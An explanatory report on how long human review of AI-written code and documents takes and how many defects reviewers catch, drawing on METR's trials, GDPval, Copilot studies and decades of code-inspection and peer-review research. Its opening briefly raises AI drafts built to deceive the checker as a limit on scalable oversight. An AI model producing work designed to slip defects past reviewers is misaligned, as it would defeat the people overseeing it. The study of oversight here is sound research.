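# The measured cost and accuracy of human review of AI-generated code and documents

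## What has to be measured to compare checking with producing?

Human review of AI-generated work is the reading, testing and judging that a person does before relying on code or a document that an AI system drafted. People who use AI for such work are usually told to check the result. Whether checking and correcting a draft takes less effort than doing the job themselves depends on how long the review takes, how long the job would have taken, and the errors they miss.

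Comparing checking with producing also bears on whether people can oversee AI systems, since one argument that they can is that judging work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes it as the principle behind training AI models on human feedback. Studies of people reviewing code and documents test the claim only on ordinary work, and their results may not carry over to drafts built to deceive the checker.

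### The terms

Production time is the working time a person needs to do the task unaided, from receiving it to handing over the result. It includes any time they spend rereading their own work.

Checking time is the working time a person spends reading, testing and judging a draft. It excludes the time the draft waits in a queue before anyone opens it. Being able to test a draft can make a large difference to checking time. Leike leaves open whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer is not allowed to run it, and suggests that rewriting the code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Repair time is the working time needed to fix or redo a draft after someone finds a defect.

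A defect is anything in the finished work that would make its owner send the work back if they knew about it, such as a bug, a wrong figure or a missing warning. The draft defect rate is the share of drafts that contain a defect before anyone checks them. The detection rate is the share of defects that the reviewer finds. An escaped defect is one that remains in the work after review. A false alarm is a reviewer's report of a defect where there is none.

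Agreement between reviewers cannot be used as a detection rate, because two committees that overlook the same mistake also agree. Writers sometimes treat it as one. Leike points to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

### The bookkeeping

Two short formulas connect these quantities. They follow Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves. It is the work of a single independent researcher with substantial help from an AI model, but the algebra is short enough to verify by hand:

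assisted time = instructing + waiting + checking + (draft defect rate × detection rate × repair time)

escaped defects = draft defect rate × (1 − detection rate)

The time formula includes repair time only for defects that the reviewer finds. An unnoticed defect adds nothing to the reviewer's time, but it affects whoever encounters it later.

Lijo gives the example of two analysts who must each write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the AI draft against the filings and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. Some invented figures show how such times could arise. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to instruct the AI, 1 minute to wait and 25 minutes to check. Suppose also that 30% of drafts contain a defect, the checker finds 70% of defects, and a repair takes 15 minutes. The assisted time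 is then 5 + 1 + 25 + (0.30 × 0.70 × 15), or about 34 minutes, and a defect remains in 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, of the results. Without the check, the time falls to 6 minutes, but 30% of the results contain a defect.

| | Unaided | AI draft, checked | AI draft, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per brief | 90 | 34 | 6 |
| Speed-up over unaided work | 1 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Briefs with a defect | needs its own measurement | 9% | 30% |

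Judged only by time, skipping the check is far better. A study that reports only time would therefore make the careless analyst look better, while a study that reports only accuracy would omit the 28 minutes per brief that the careful analyst spent to lower the defect rate by 21 percentage points. Neither study could settle whether checking is more efficient than producing. Even with both numbers, the choice depends on how much trouble a missed defect causes the person who has to deal with it.

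The table's empty cell is the defect rate for briefs the analyst writes unaided. People working unaided also make mistakes, and if 9% of this analyst's own briefs contained a defect, the checked AI draft would save 56 minutes with no loss of quality. Lijo therefore recommends that an auditor inspect finished work produced both ways, without knowing which method produced each piece.

The formulas also leave out false alarms, which add time but don't affect escaped defects. If the checker wrongly queried one brief in five and spent ten minutes on each query, the average time would rise from 34 to 36 minutes, while the share of briefs with an escaped defect would stay at 9%. The formulas also assume that every repair works and that each draft has at most one defect. The second assumption matters because researchers usually count detection per defect, while an owner receives a whole document.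 If every defective draft had three defects, and the checker had a separate 70% chance of finding each, only about a third of those drafts would end up free of defects. About 20% of all briefs would then contain a defect, at the same detection rate.

### The upper limit on speed-up

Repair can add time but never subtract it, so assisted time cannot fall below instructing + waiting + checking. The speed-up can therefore never exceed

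production time ÷ (instructing + waiting + checking).

In the example, the limit is 90 ÷ 31, or about 2.9. Even an AI system that never made a mistake would not get the analyst past this limit if the analyst still spent 25 minutes checking. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Faster drafting would hardly help, since waiting takes only one of the 31 minutes. Only spending less time on instructing or checking would raise the limit by much, and less checking may let more defects through.

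In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a similar calculation for professional work. They collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and asked experts to compare unlabelled AI and human results. On a set of 220 tasks, professionals reported taking 404 minutes on average to do the work, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced its drafts about 90 times faster than the professionals. The researchers then added the time to review every draft and to completely redo the 61% that graders did not rate above the human's version, which reduced the speed-up from 90 to 1.12. For GPT-4o, an older model whose drafts won only 12.5% of comparisons, the speed-up was 0.87, meaning that trying the AI first took longer than doing the work without it.

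Lijo calculates an upper limit of about 3.6 for GPT-5's speed-up by dividing 404 minutes by the sum of 109 minutes for review and roughly 4.5 for the model. How far the true speed-up falls below that depends heavily on what counts as a defect. A draft that fails to beat an experienced professional's may still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often chose "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If owners would send back only bad or catastrophic drafts, the draft defect rate would be at most about 18%, and the same formula would give a speed-up of roughly 2.2.

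Other choices in the estimate favor the AI. The formula omits the time spent writing instructions and assumes that review catches every defect. Patwardhan and colleagues themselves note that the formula does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### Measuring the time

People who choose to use AI differ from people who do not, and they use it for some tasks more than others, so simply comparing work done with and without AI is misleading. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI to tasks or people at random. Any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is then an effect of the AI.

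*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Defining the tasks before the coin flip matters because developers with AI may write longer code or split one job into several, which would raise a count of lines or changes even if no more work got done.

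In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers estimated afterwards that AI had shortened their work by 20%, but the times they logged for each task showed that AI had lengthened it by 19%. An overall impression of time saved is therefore a poor substitute for a record of each task. The researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to separate time spent instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. When AI was allowed, developers spent 4% of their time waiting and 9% reviewing or cleaning up AI output. The 9% therefore includes some repair time as well as checking time.

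A trial of this kind measures the average effect of AI across tasks. Each developer did each task once, either with AI or without it, so nobody observed how long that task would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed the public data and found them consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Such trials have also become harder to run. When METR (2026) began a second one in August 2025, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Some could not say how long a task had taken because they did other work while the AI system ran. Some also reported that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, which undermines a comparison of times alone. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would reduce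 the withholding of tasks, but METR expects that it would also lead more people to decline to join and make a real effect harder to detect.

Many studies of code use records instead of trials, and their usual unit is the pull request. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, defines this as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a separate line of work, into another. Colleagues comment on the changed lines, automated tests run, the author revises, and someone merges the result. Pull requests are convenient to study because GitHub keeps the comments and a timeline for each one. However, the record of an approval does not show how much effort went into the review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reading every changed part of the code and running the relevant tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve". It also cites a report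 that an AI system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and notes that this figure does not measure the depth of review or the number of defects that escaped it.

### Measuring the defects

A detection rate is the share of existing defects that reviewers find, but in real work nobody knows how many defects exist. Researchers get around this with planted defects, which they insert themselves so that they know what reviewers should find. A natural defect is one that the author, human or AI, made without being told to.

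McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used both planted and natural bugs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, which gave them an exact list for scoring later reviewers. The natural bugs came from code that a human rater had already marked down for a clear fault. Neither set is a fair sample of the bugs a reviewer meets. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, partly because the contractors had to look for bugs that an AI reviewer would sometimes miss. The natural bugs were easier to find, since a person had already caught each one.

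Planted defects can also be too easy to find, and Lijo warns that they can overstate detection. In his experiment, which used AI models rather than people as reviewers, the reviewer caught 89% of planted errors that left a duplicate figure in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A detection rate from planted defects is exact for the mix the experimenter chose, but it applies to real work only to the extent that the mix resembles the defects found there. It also doesn't measure the draft defect rate.

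Planting bugs can also inflate the count of false alarms. *DeepBugs* (2018) tested its automatic bug detector on large numbers of artificial bugs, and had to assume that every inserted change was a real bug and that all the original code was correct, so a warning about a real bug in the original code counts as a false alarm.

Natural defects are hard to count because they come to light slowly. For *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022), three analysts examined 3,261 candidate pull requests and identified 224 with at least one bug report. Such a count is a minimum for escaped defects because it excludes bugs that nobody has reported yet.

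*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for AI bug-finders, estimates how incomplete a list of known bugs can be. It collected 2,457 bugs that were present in snapshots of software projects and that people later fixed. From the pace of those fixes, it estimates that people would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs in the snapshots within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. Even a perfect reviewer, reporting exactly the bugs that people would eventually fix, would appear to be right only 26% to 47% of the time, because its other correct reports would not match a known bug and would be counted as false alarms.

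## How fast and how accurate was human review before AI?

Reviewers missed many defects in other people's work long before AI drafted any of it. Missing 40% of the bugs in AI-written code would be alarming if reviewers caught nearly all the bugs in human-written code, but not if they had always missed that many. Software engineers have measured the miss rate for human-written code since the 1970s, and other researchers have run similar tests on spreadsheets and journal submissions.

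### Formal inspection and its replacement

The best-known early method is formal inspection, in which a small team reads a piece of code together under fixed rules. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM ran it. A team usually has four members: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, who leads the meeting and preferably comes from another project. The team works through five steps.

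1. Overview: the team learns the background to the program. A code inspection can skip this step if the team has already inspected the design.
2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. Inspection: one member, usually the programmer, explains the logic aloud in their own words and covers every branch at least once. When someone recognises an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
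4. Rework: the programmer or designer fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator confirms that every fix is in place. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

For operating-system code, Fagan gave typical speeds of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He advised against sessions longer than two hours, because teams then found fewer errors.

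At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a business application of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected first the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and neither the final acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. That figure combines both inspections, so the code inspection alone caught less. It also omits any error that nobody had noticed after six months. In a case from systems programming, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

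Fagan argued that inspection saved time overall because errors take far longer to fix later. Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62 programmer-days for the project, and it took 46.5, including the inspection meetings. That saving depends on the estimate being accurate, because nobody wrote the same program without inspections. In a study at IBM, design inspections saved a net 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and code inspections saved 51, but a further inspection after the programmers had tested each part took 20 hours more than it saved.

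Few firms adopted the full formal inspection procedure. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) attributes the low uptake to complaints about time and cost. The usual practice today is a lighter review, in which one or two colleagues read a pull request at their own desks. They don't have to meet, take set roles or count errors. Without an error count, everyday review is much harder to evaluate than formal inspection.

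### Detection when the faults are known

Fagan could find out what the inspectors had missed only through later testing and use. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) used programs whose faults they already knew. They recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, along with 42 advanced students. The four programs ranged from about 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults in total. The original programmers had introduced most of the faults accidentally, and the researchers planted the rest. One program filled empty space in its input with the letter z, so it ignored any genuine line that began with z. Another reported the length of a list as one less than it was.

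Each person checked three programs, using a different method for each. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs based on the specification and ran the program without reading its code. In structural testing, they read the code, chose inputs that would make every statement run, and only then compared the output with the specification.

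On average, people found 50% of the faults in a program. Professionals found about 60% by reading, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. But one group of students found about as many faults by reading as by functional testing, and in the other group the three methods did not differ reliably.

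The professionals' result is relevant to Leike's question about whether code stays easy to judge when the reviewer cannot run it. They found more faults by reading code without running it than by testing it, though each method was better at finding certain kinds of fault. Reading was best for interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, but readers still found slightly less than half of them. Functional testing found about two thirds of the faults that sent a program down the wrong path, while reading found 43%.

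Rushing doesn't explain the faults these reviewers missed, either. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs averaging about 230 lines, or a little over 80 lines an hour. The programs had no explanatory comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for readers, so ordinary code might be easier to review.

Testers also missed failures when they ran the program. Their inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but they reported only 70% of those. One program's error message included the words "word to long". When the message appeared in their output, testers failed to report the spelling mistake nearly three quarters of the time, though some may have thought it too trivial to mention.

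Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. The average answer was 75%, while the true average was 50%. Among people who had read the code, those who thought they had found more faults usually had. After functional testing, people's estimates were unrelated to how many faults they had found. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a measured detection rate, especially if they have only run the program.

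Reviewers did worse in a test on security flaws. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average, each developer found slightly more than two, or about a third, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible problems.

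### Reading speed and the size of a change

Reviewers can choose how fast to read, so the cost of review depends partly on whether reading more slowly finds more faults. Basili and Selby found no relation between how long people spent on a program and how many of its faults they found. But this comparison between people does not show what would happen if one of them slowed down, because some may have taken longer out of care and others because they were struggling.

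*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses data from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which developers write a series of small programs and log their time and every defect they find. Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Reading speed affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after the analysis accounted for each developer's ability. When developers kept to the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour, they found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

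The developers in this course reviewed their own programs. They already knew what the code was supposed to do, which saves time, but they could also repeat the misunderstanding that had caused the defect. They also chose their own speed. Stopping to record each defect lowers the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour, so part of the link between slow reading and good detection could exist because finding more defects slows the reviewer down.

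Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, used data from a later version of the same course to track when 92 engineers introduced and removed defects. The engineers worked from personal checklists of their usual mistakes. Of the coding defects an engineer eventually found, 62% were found in the engineer's own code review, about 17% during compilation, and 21% in testing.

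The true detection rate must be lower than 62%, because some defects also survived testing. Vallespir and Nichols assumed that testing catches half of the defects that reach it. On that assumption, 21 more defects would remain after testing, and the review would have caught 62 of 121, or 51%. The engineers also reviewed their code before compiling it, so some of the defects they caught were probably slips that a compiler would have reported automatically. Modern reviewers usually see code after software has removed such slips, so they would have fewer easy defects to find.

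In the same records, engineers spent about 28 minutes of code review for each defect they removed, compared with 39 minutes of testing. Vallespir and Nichols also report a larger ratio, 2 minutes in review against 14 in testing, but it covers only the time spent on each individual defect. They counted the time to find a defect in review as zero, because the reader sees it directly, and so left out the hours of reading. The 28 and 39 minutes also involve different defects, because testing had to deal with whatever the review had missed.

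People often read faster than this advice allows. In his doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) found that teams may hold every review their process requires and still exceed the recommended speed.

The most widely repeated advice on the size of a change comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. It published a study of about 2,500 lightweight reviews at the network-equipment maker Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* lists the study's recommendations as 200 lines per review, 400 at most, and a speed below 500 lines an hour. In the Cisco data, reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per thousand lines than average. Of the reviews done faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer than average.

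The study measured defects found per thousand lines, not the share of defects that reviewers found. A long change may be mostly simple, repetitive code with few defects, and reviewers may rightly read it quickly. The advice agrees with the results from the training course, but the Cisco data alone do not show that splitting a 1,000-line change into five parts would help reviewers find more of its defects.

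### What everyday review is for

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted several hundred review comments by subject. Developers and managers most often gave finding defects as their reason for reviewing code, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, and many of those were about small, local problems. Comments on improving the code, such as by making it more readable or consistent, were about twice as common. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through a team and let people suggest better solutions.

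*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) found a similar balance. The study classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made to code during review in two projects. About 75% improved maintainability (how easily people can understand and alter the code later), and 25% corrected how the program behaved.

Google introduced code review largely to keep its code readable. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied the practice at Google using interviews, a survey and the records of nine million reviewed changes. Developers described review as a way to teach colleagues, maintain shared standards, control what enters the code and prevent accidents. The median change was 24 lines, which would take about seven minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. Most changes had a single reviewer, and developers spent roughly three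 hours a week reviewing.

A review that finds no bugs may therefore still have done what the team wanted. If the project's owner would send back code that is confusing to read, then confusing code is a defect, and counting only bugs understates what reviewers catch. But missed bugs can still do harm, and a team that relies on everyday review as its main protection against them is relying on a process in which only a minority of comments are about bugs. None of these three studies provides a detection rate, because they record what reviewers commented on or changed, not what they overlooked.

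### Spreadsheets and manuscripts

People reviewing spreadsheets find about the same share of errors as people reading code. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had students look for planted errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If each person had an independent 63% chance of catching each error, three people together would find about 95%, so the students must often have missed the same ones. Professionals checking a large spreadsheet from their own workplace might do better or worse than students with a short exercise.

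Peer reviewers of medical research found a much smaller share. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned an average of two weaknesses, or 25%. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not raise the average.

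Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* Their trial involved 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors in each paper.

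These rates count only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight. But incomplete reporting cannot explain all of the misses. Among reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper, fewer than 40% mentioned that the trial it described had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, an error serious enough to undermine its results.

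Researchers chose the errors in both the spreadsheet and manuscript studies and could have made either task easier or harder, so the detection rates of 63% and about 30% don't show that prose is twice as hard to check. A student checking a formula can also recalculate it, whereas a peer reviewer usually has no access to the underlying data and must judge whether the methods support the conclusions. Leike's figures suggest that reviewing a machine-learning paper takes a very small fraction of the effort of writing one. But if reviewers in that field detect errors at anything like the rate of the BMJ's reviewers, they miss most of them.

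### Review time against writing time

The Cisco study recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, which takes two hours at 200 lines an hour. The Aetna programmers produced 4,439 statements in 46.5 working days, or about 95 a day, including design, testing and inspection meetings. At that speed, 400 lines would take a little over four days to produce, or about 33 hours at eight hours a day. One careful reading would therefore add about 6% to the production time.

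A formal inspection takes more working time because several people take part. At the speeds Fagan reports for code inspection at Aetna, each member of a team of four would spend about 1.3 hours preparing and meeting, or 5.2 hours in total, which is 16% of the production time. At the slower speeds he reports for operating-system code, the team would spend about 23 hours in total, although such code probably also took longer to write.

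Comparing review only with the coding stage gives a very different ratio. Vallespir and Nichols cite earlier advice from the same training course that review should take about 65% as long as coding, so a two-hour review would go with about three hours of coding. This is much higher than 6% partly because coding is only one part of producing a program and partly because people on the course wrote code much faster than programmers in industry. The whole job is the fairer comparison for deciding whether to write something or check it, since a person who writes a program also has to design and test it.

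Before AI, these reviewing hours came on top of the hours spent writing. With an AI draft, review could replace much of the writing, and spending two hours instead of 33 would save a lot of time if the reader caught every error. But if the 400 lines contained errors at the Aetna rate of 46 per thousand, there would be about 18. A reader who found 55% of them would miss about eight, and a team that matched Aetna's 82% across its two inspections would miss about three. Testing would remove some of the remaining errors, but the time it takes should also count as checking time.

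The table gives detection rates for human work. "Known" means the rate counts only defects that somebody eventually found, so the true rate may be lower.

| Study | Reviewers | Defects | Detection rate | Time or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, at Aetna | Teams of 3 to 5 | Natural, in design and code | 82% of known | 539 statements an hour in code meetings |
| Basili and Selby, reading only | 32 professionals | 28 known faults in three programs | About 60% | About 80 lines an hour, averaged over all methods |
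| Basili and Selby, all methods | 74 professionals and students | 34 known faults in four programs | 50% | 3.3 hours per program |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Developers checking their own code | Natural | More than half | 200 lines an hour or slower |
| Vallespir and Nichols | Engineers checking their own code | Natural | 62% of known; 51% adjusted | 28 minutes per defect |
| Edmundson and colleagues | 30 hired developers | 7 known vulnerabilities | About 33% | – |
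| Panko | Students working alone | Planted, in a spreadsheet | 63% | – |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal reviewers | 8 planted weaknesses | About 25% | – |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal reviewers at the start | 9 planted major errors per paper | 29% to 33% | – |

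## How long does checking AI-written code take compared with writing it?

One careful reading adds an estimated 6% or so to the time needed to write a program, but that estimate combines figures from separate projects, all older than AI coding tools. Since 2022, researchers have timed programmers working with AI-written code. Some report a few seconds of checking per suggestion, and others report that a whole task took 19% longer. These results are compatible because the researchers timed different things.

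### Checking, working and waiting

A programmer may spend only seconds or minutes judging each piece of code that an AI tool produces. The working time for the whole task is longer because it also includes instructing the AI, writing the rest of the code and fixing errors. Neither of these times includes the hours or days that the finished pull request may wait for a colleague to review it.

A pull request can be waiting for most of the time it is open. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) gives a median review time of 2.5 hours at Meta, counted from when the author publishes the change. If a typical change at Meta takes about seven minutes to read carefully, as one at Google would, reading takes up roughly 5% of that time.

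Software vendors' published figures on slow review mostly measure elapsed time, which includes the time a pull request spends waiting. A long wait can hold up a whole team, but a reviewer who leaves a pull request overnight and then approves it in five minutes has spent only five minutes checking it. A rise in waiting time could mean that AI-written code is harder to check, or only that reviewers have more pull requests to review.

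### Seconds spent on each suggestion

The most detailed record of checking dates from when AI tools mainly completed the line or function a programmer was typing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which offered a suggestion in grey text whenever the programmer paused. Copilot's log recorded when each suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, but not what the programmer was doing between those events.

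To fill the gaps, the researchers asked 21 programmers to label their own activity. Each worked for up to 20 minutes on one of eight short tasks, such as analysing a dataset or adding a feature to existing code. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen, split into segments at every event in the log. They gave each segment one of 12 labels, including writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, and thinking about or verifying a suggestion.

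Verifying AI suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Sessions lasted about 12 minutes on average, so programmers spent a little under three minutes verifying. Verifying suggestions and editing accepted ones together took about 34% of the session. Programmers varied a great deal, and verifying was the largest activity for only six of the 21.

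The 22.4% probably understates checking as this reference defines it. It leaves out testing, because running the code to see whether it worked had its own label. Each segment could also have only one label, so if a programmer studied a suggestion and then began typing, the whole segment counted as writing.

Programmers often accepted a suggestion before they had finished judging it. Some wanted to see it with syntax highlighting. Others had to accept it first because Copilot sometimes offered a function one line at a time, and an early line might refer to something that a later line would define. When programmers put off judging a suggestion, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds on it before accepting. When Mozannar and colleagues included the checking done afterwards, the average rose to 15.21 seconds, so nearly four fifths of the checking time came after acceptance. The median rose less,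 from about 2 seconds to 6.5, because a few long checks pulled up the average.

The fivefold increase applies only to suggestions that programmers accepted intending to check them later. For suggestions they verified before accepting, the average time rose from about 4 seconds to 7. Programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred judging, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. A tool that stops measuring when the programmer presses "accept" would therefore miss much of the checking, and would count many suggestions as successes even though the programmer later edited them.

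The experiment doesn't show whether checking was quicker than writing, because all 21 programmers used Copilot for the tasks. Seventeen thought it had made them faster, but the experiment didn't measure that. The timings also don't carry over well to newer tools, because the accepted suggestions averaged only about 70 characters. There is no reason to think a programmer could check a change of several hundred lines at the same speed per character.

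### METR's trial of whole tasks

To compare AI-assisted work with unaided work, researchers have to time whole tasks done both ways, as Becker and colleagues did in METR's randomised trial. The 16 developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The 246 tasks included fixing bugs and adding features, and developers could use AI on 136 of them, chosen by coin flip. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

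The recorded time covers the developer's work on the task, including making changes a colleague requested after reviewing the pull request. It excludes the colleague's time, so the trial would not have measured any extra time colleagues spent reviewing AI-written code.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Developers reported their own times, but the lengths of their screen recordings for the same tasks gave almost the same result.

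The researchers labelled 143 hours of video to see how developers spent their time. They kept the 74 recordings that were complete and agreed with the reported times, including 44 from tasks that allowed AI. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time prompting the AI and were idle somewhat more often.

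At the trial's average slowdown, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes spent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take 108 minutes, so review and cleanup account for only part of the slowdown. However, the 11 minutes exclude some of the work of checking AI-written code, because testing and debugging were labeled separately, as in the Copilot experiment.

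The 100 minutes cover the whole task, while the 11 minutes cover only the parts that the AI drafted. Nobody measured how long the developers would have needed to write those parts by hand, so the two figures don't show that checking takes about a tenth as long as writing.

Developers who used Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and they often spent time reading, testing or altering an output before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code himself. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, three quarters said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often made major changes to it.

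Becker and colleagues suggest that AI slowed developers down partly because they knew their projects deeply, so they were already fast without it and knew much that it had no access to. One developer said the AI did not know which odd-looking line had to stay for older data to work. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, but the trial was too small to establish this firmly. People working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might therefore save time with the same tools.

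In a trial at Google, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Maddila and colleagues, who discuss the trial, give average times of 114 minutes without AI and 96 with it, and say the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as the engineers' tenure. The Google engineers all did a task the researchers had chosen, while the developers in METR's study worked on problems from projects they had helped to build.

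### How the average changes METR's result

Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19% slowdown, which is the typical proportional change in how long a task took. Lijo also found a 24% slowdown using another reasonable average, the change in total hours.

The typical proportional change in task time can differ from the change in total time. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, but with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. The halving and doubling cancel out, so the typical proportional change is zero, but the total rises from 2 hours to 2.5, or 25%. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in METR's data, where times varied more with AI than without it. A developer estimating an ordinary task might prefer the 19% figure, while a manager paying for the hours would prefer the 24%.

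Both figures adjust for a chance difference between the two groups of tasks. Before the coin flips, developers forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks later assigned to allow AI and 106 minutes for the others. Without the adjustment, total hours appear to rise by 34%.

The result is also less certain than it seems from the headline, because with only 16 developers, the margin of error depends heavily on the statistical method. Lijo used a method designed for small groups and got an interval that just includes zero. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers.

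The data also include the time developers spent fixing a pull request after a colleague had reviewed it, which indirectly measures what they missed in their own checking. On the 230 tasks with a record of this, it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The gap could easily be chance, and the researchers at METR saw no obvious difference in quality between the two sets of pull requests. Even a real gap would be hard to interpret. Colleagues might have asked for more changes because the AI-assisted code had more defects, or because there was more of it to comment on. The measure also misses any problems that colleagues didn't notice.

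### METR's later estimates

METR's first trial found a 19% slowdown with AI tools from early 2025, but its second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests a speedup. Lijo reports METR's estimates for nine developers who took part in both trials. In the second, they took 18% less time with AI when the results were averaged the same way as in the first trial, and 25% less using an average that reflects total hours.

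METR does not consider the later figures reliable because the trial had problems with recruitment and timekeeping. Some developers declined to join, and others held back tasks. If those are the developers and tasks that AI helps most, the true time saving is larger than the estimate. Errors in the recorded times could make the estimate too high or too low.

The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving could reflect better tools or developers who had learned to use them better. It isn't strong evidence of either, because it comes from nine people and a selected set of tasks, but it is enough to make the 19% figure a poor guide to current tools.

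### Time spent on code that looks AI-written

Reviewers may take longer over AI-written code because it is harder to check, or because they are suspicious of it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated these two explanations by using only human-written code. They took Python files from two open-source projects, in versions from before October 2021, planted faults in them, and labelled some segments as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional AI tool.

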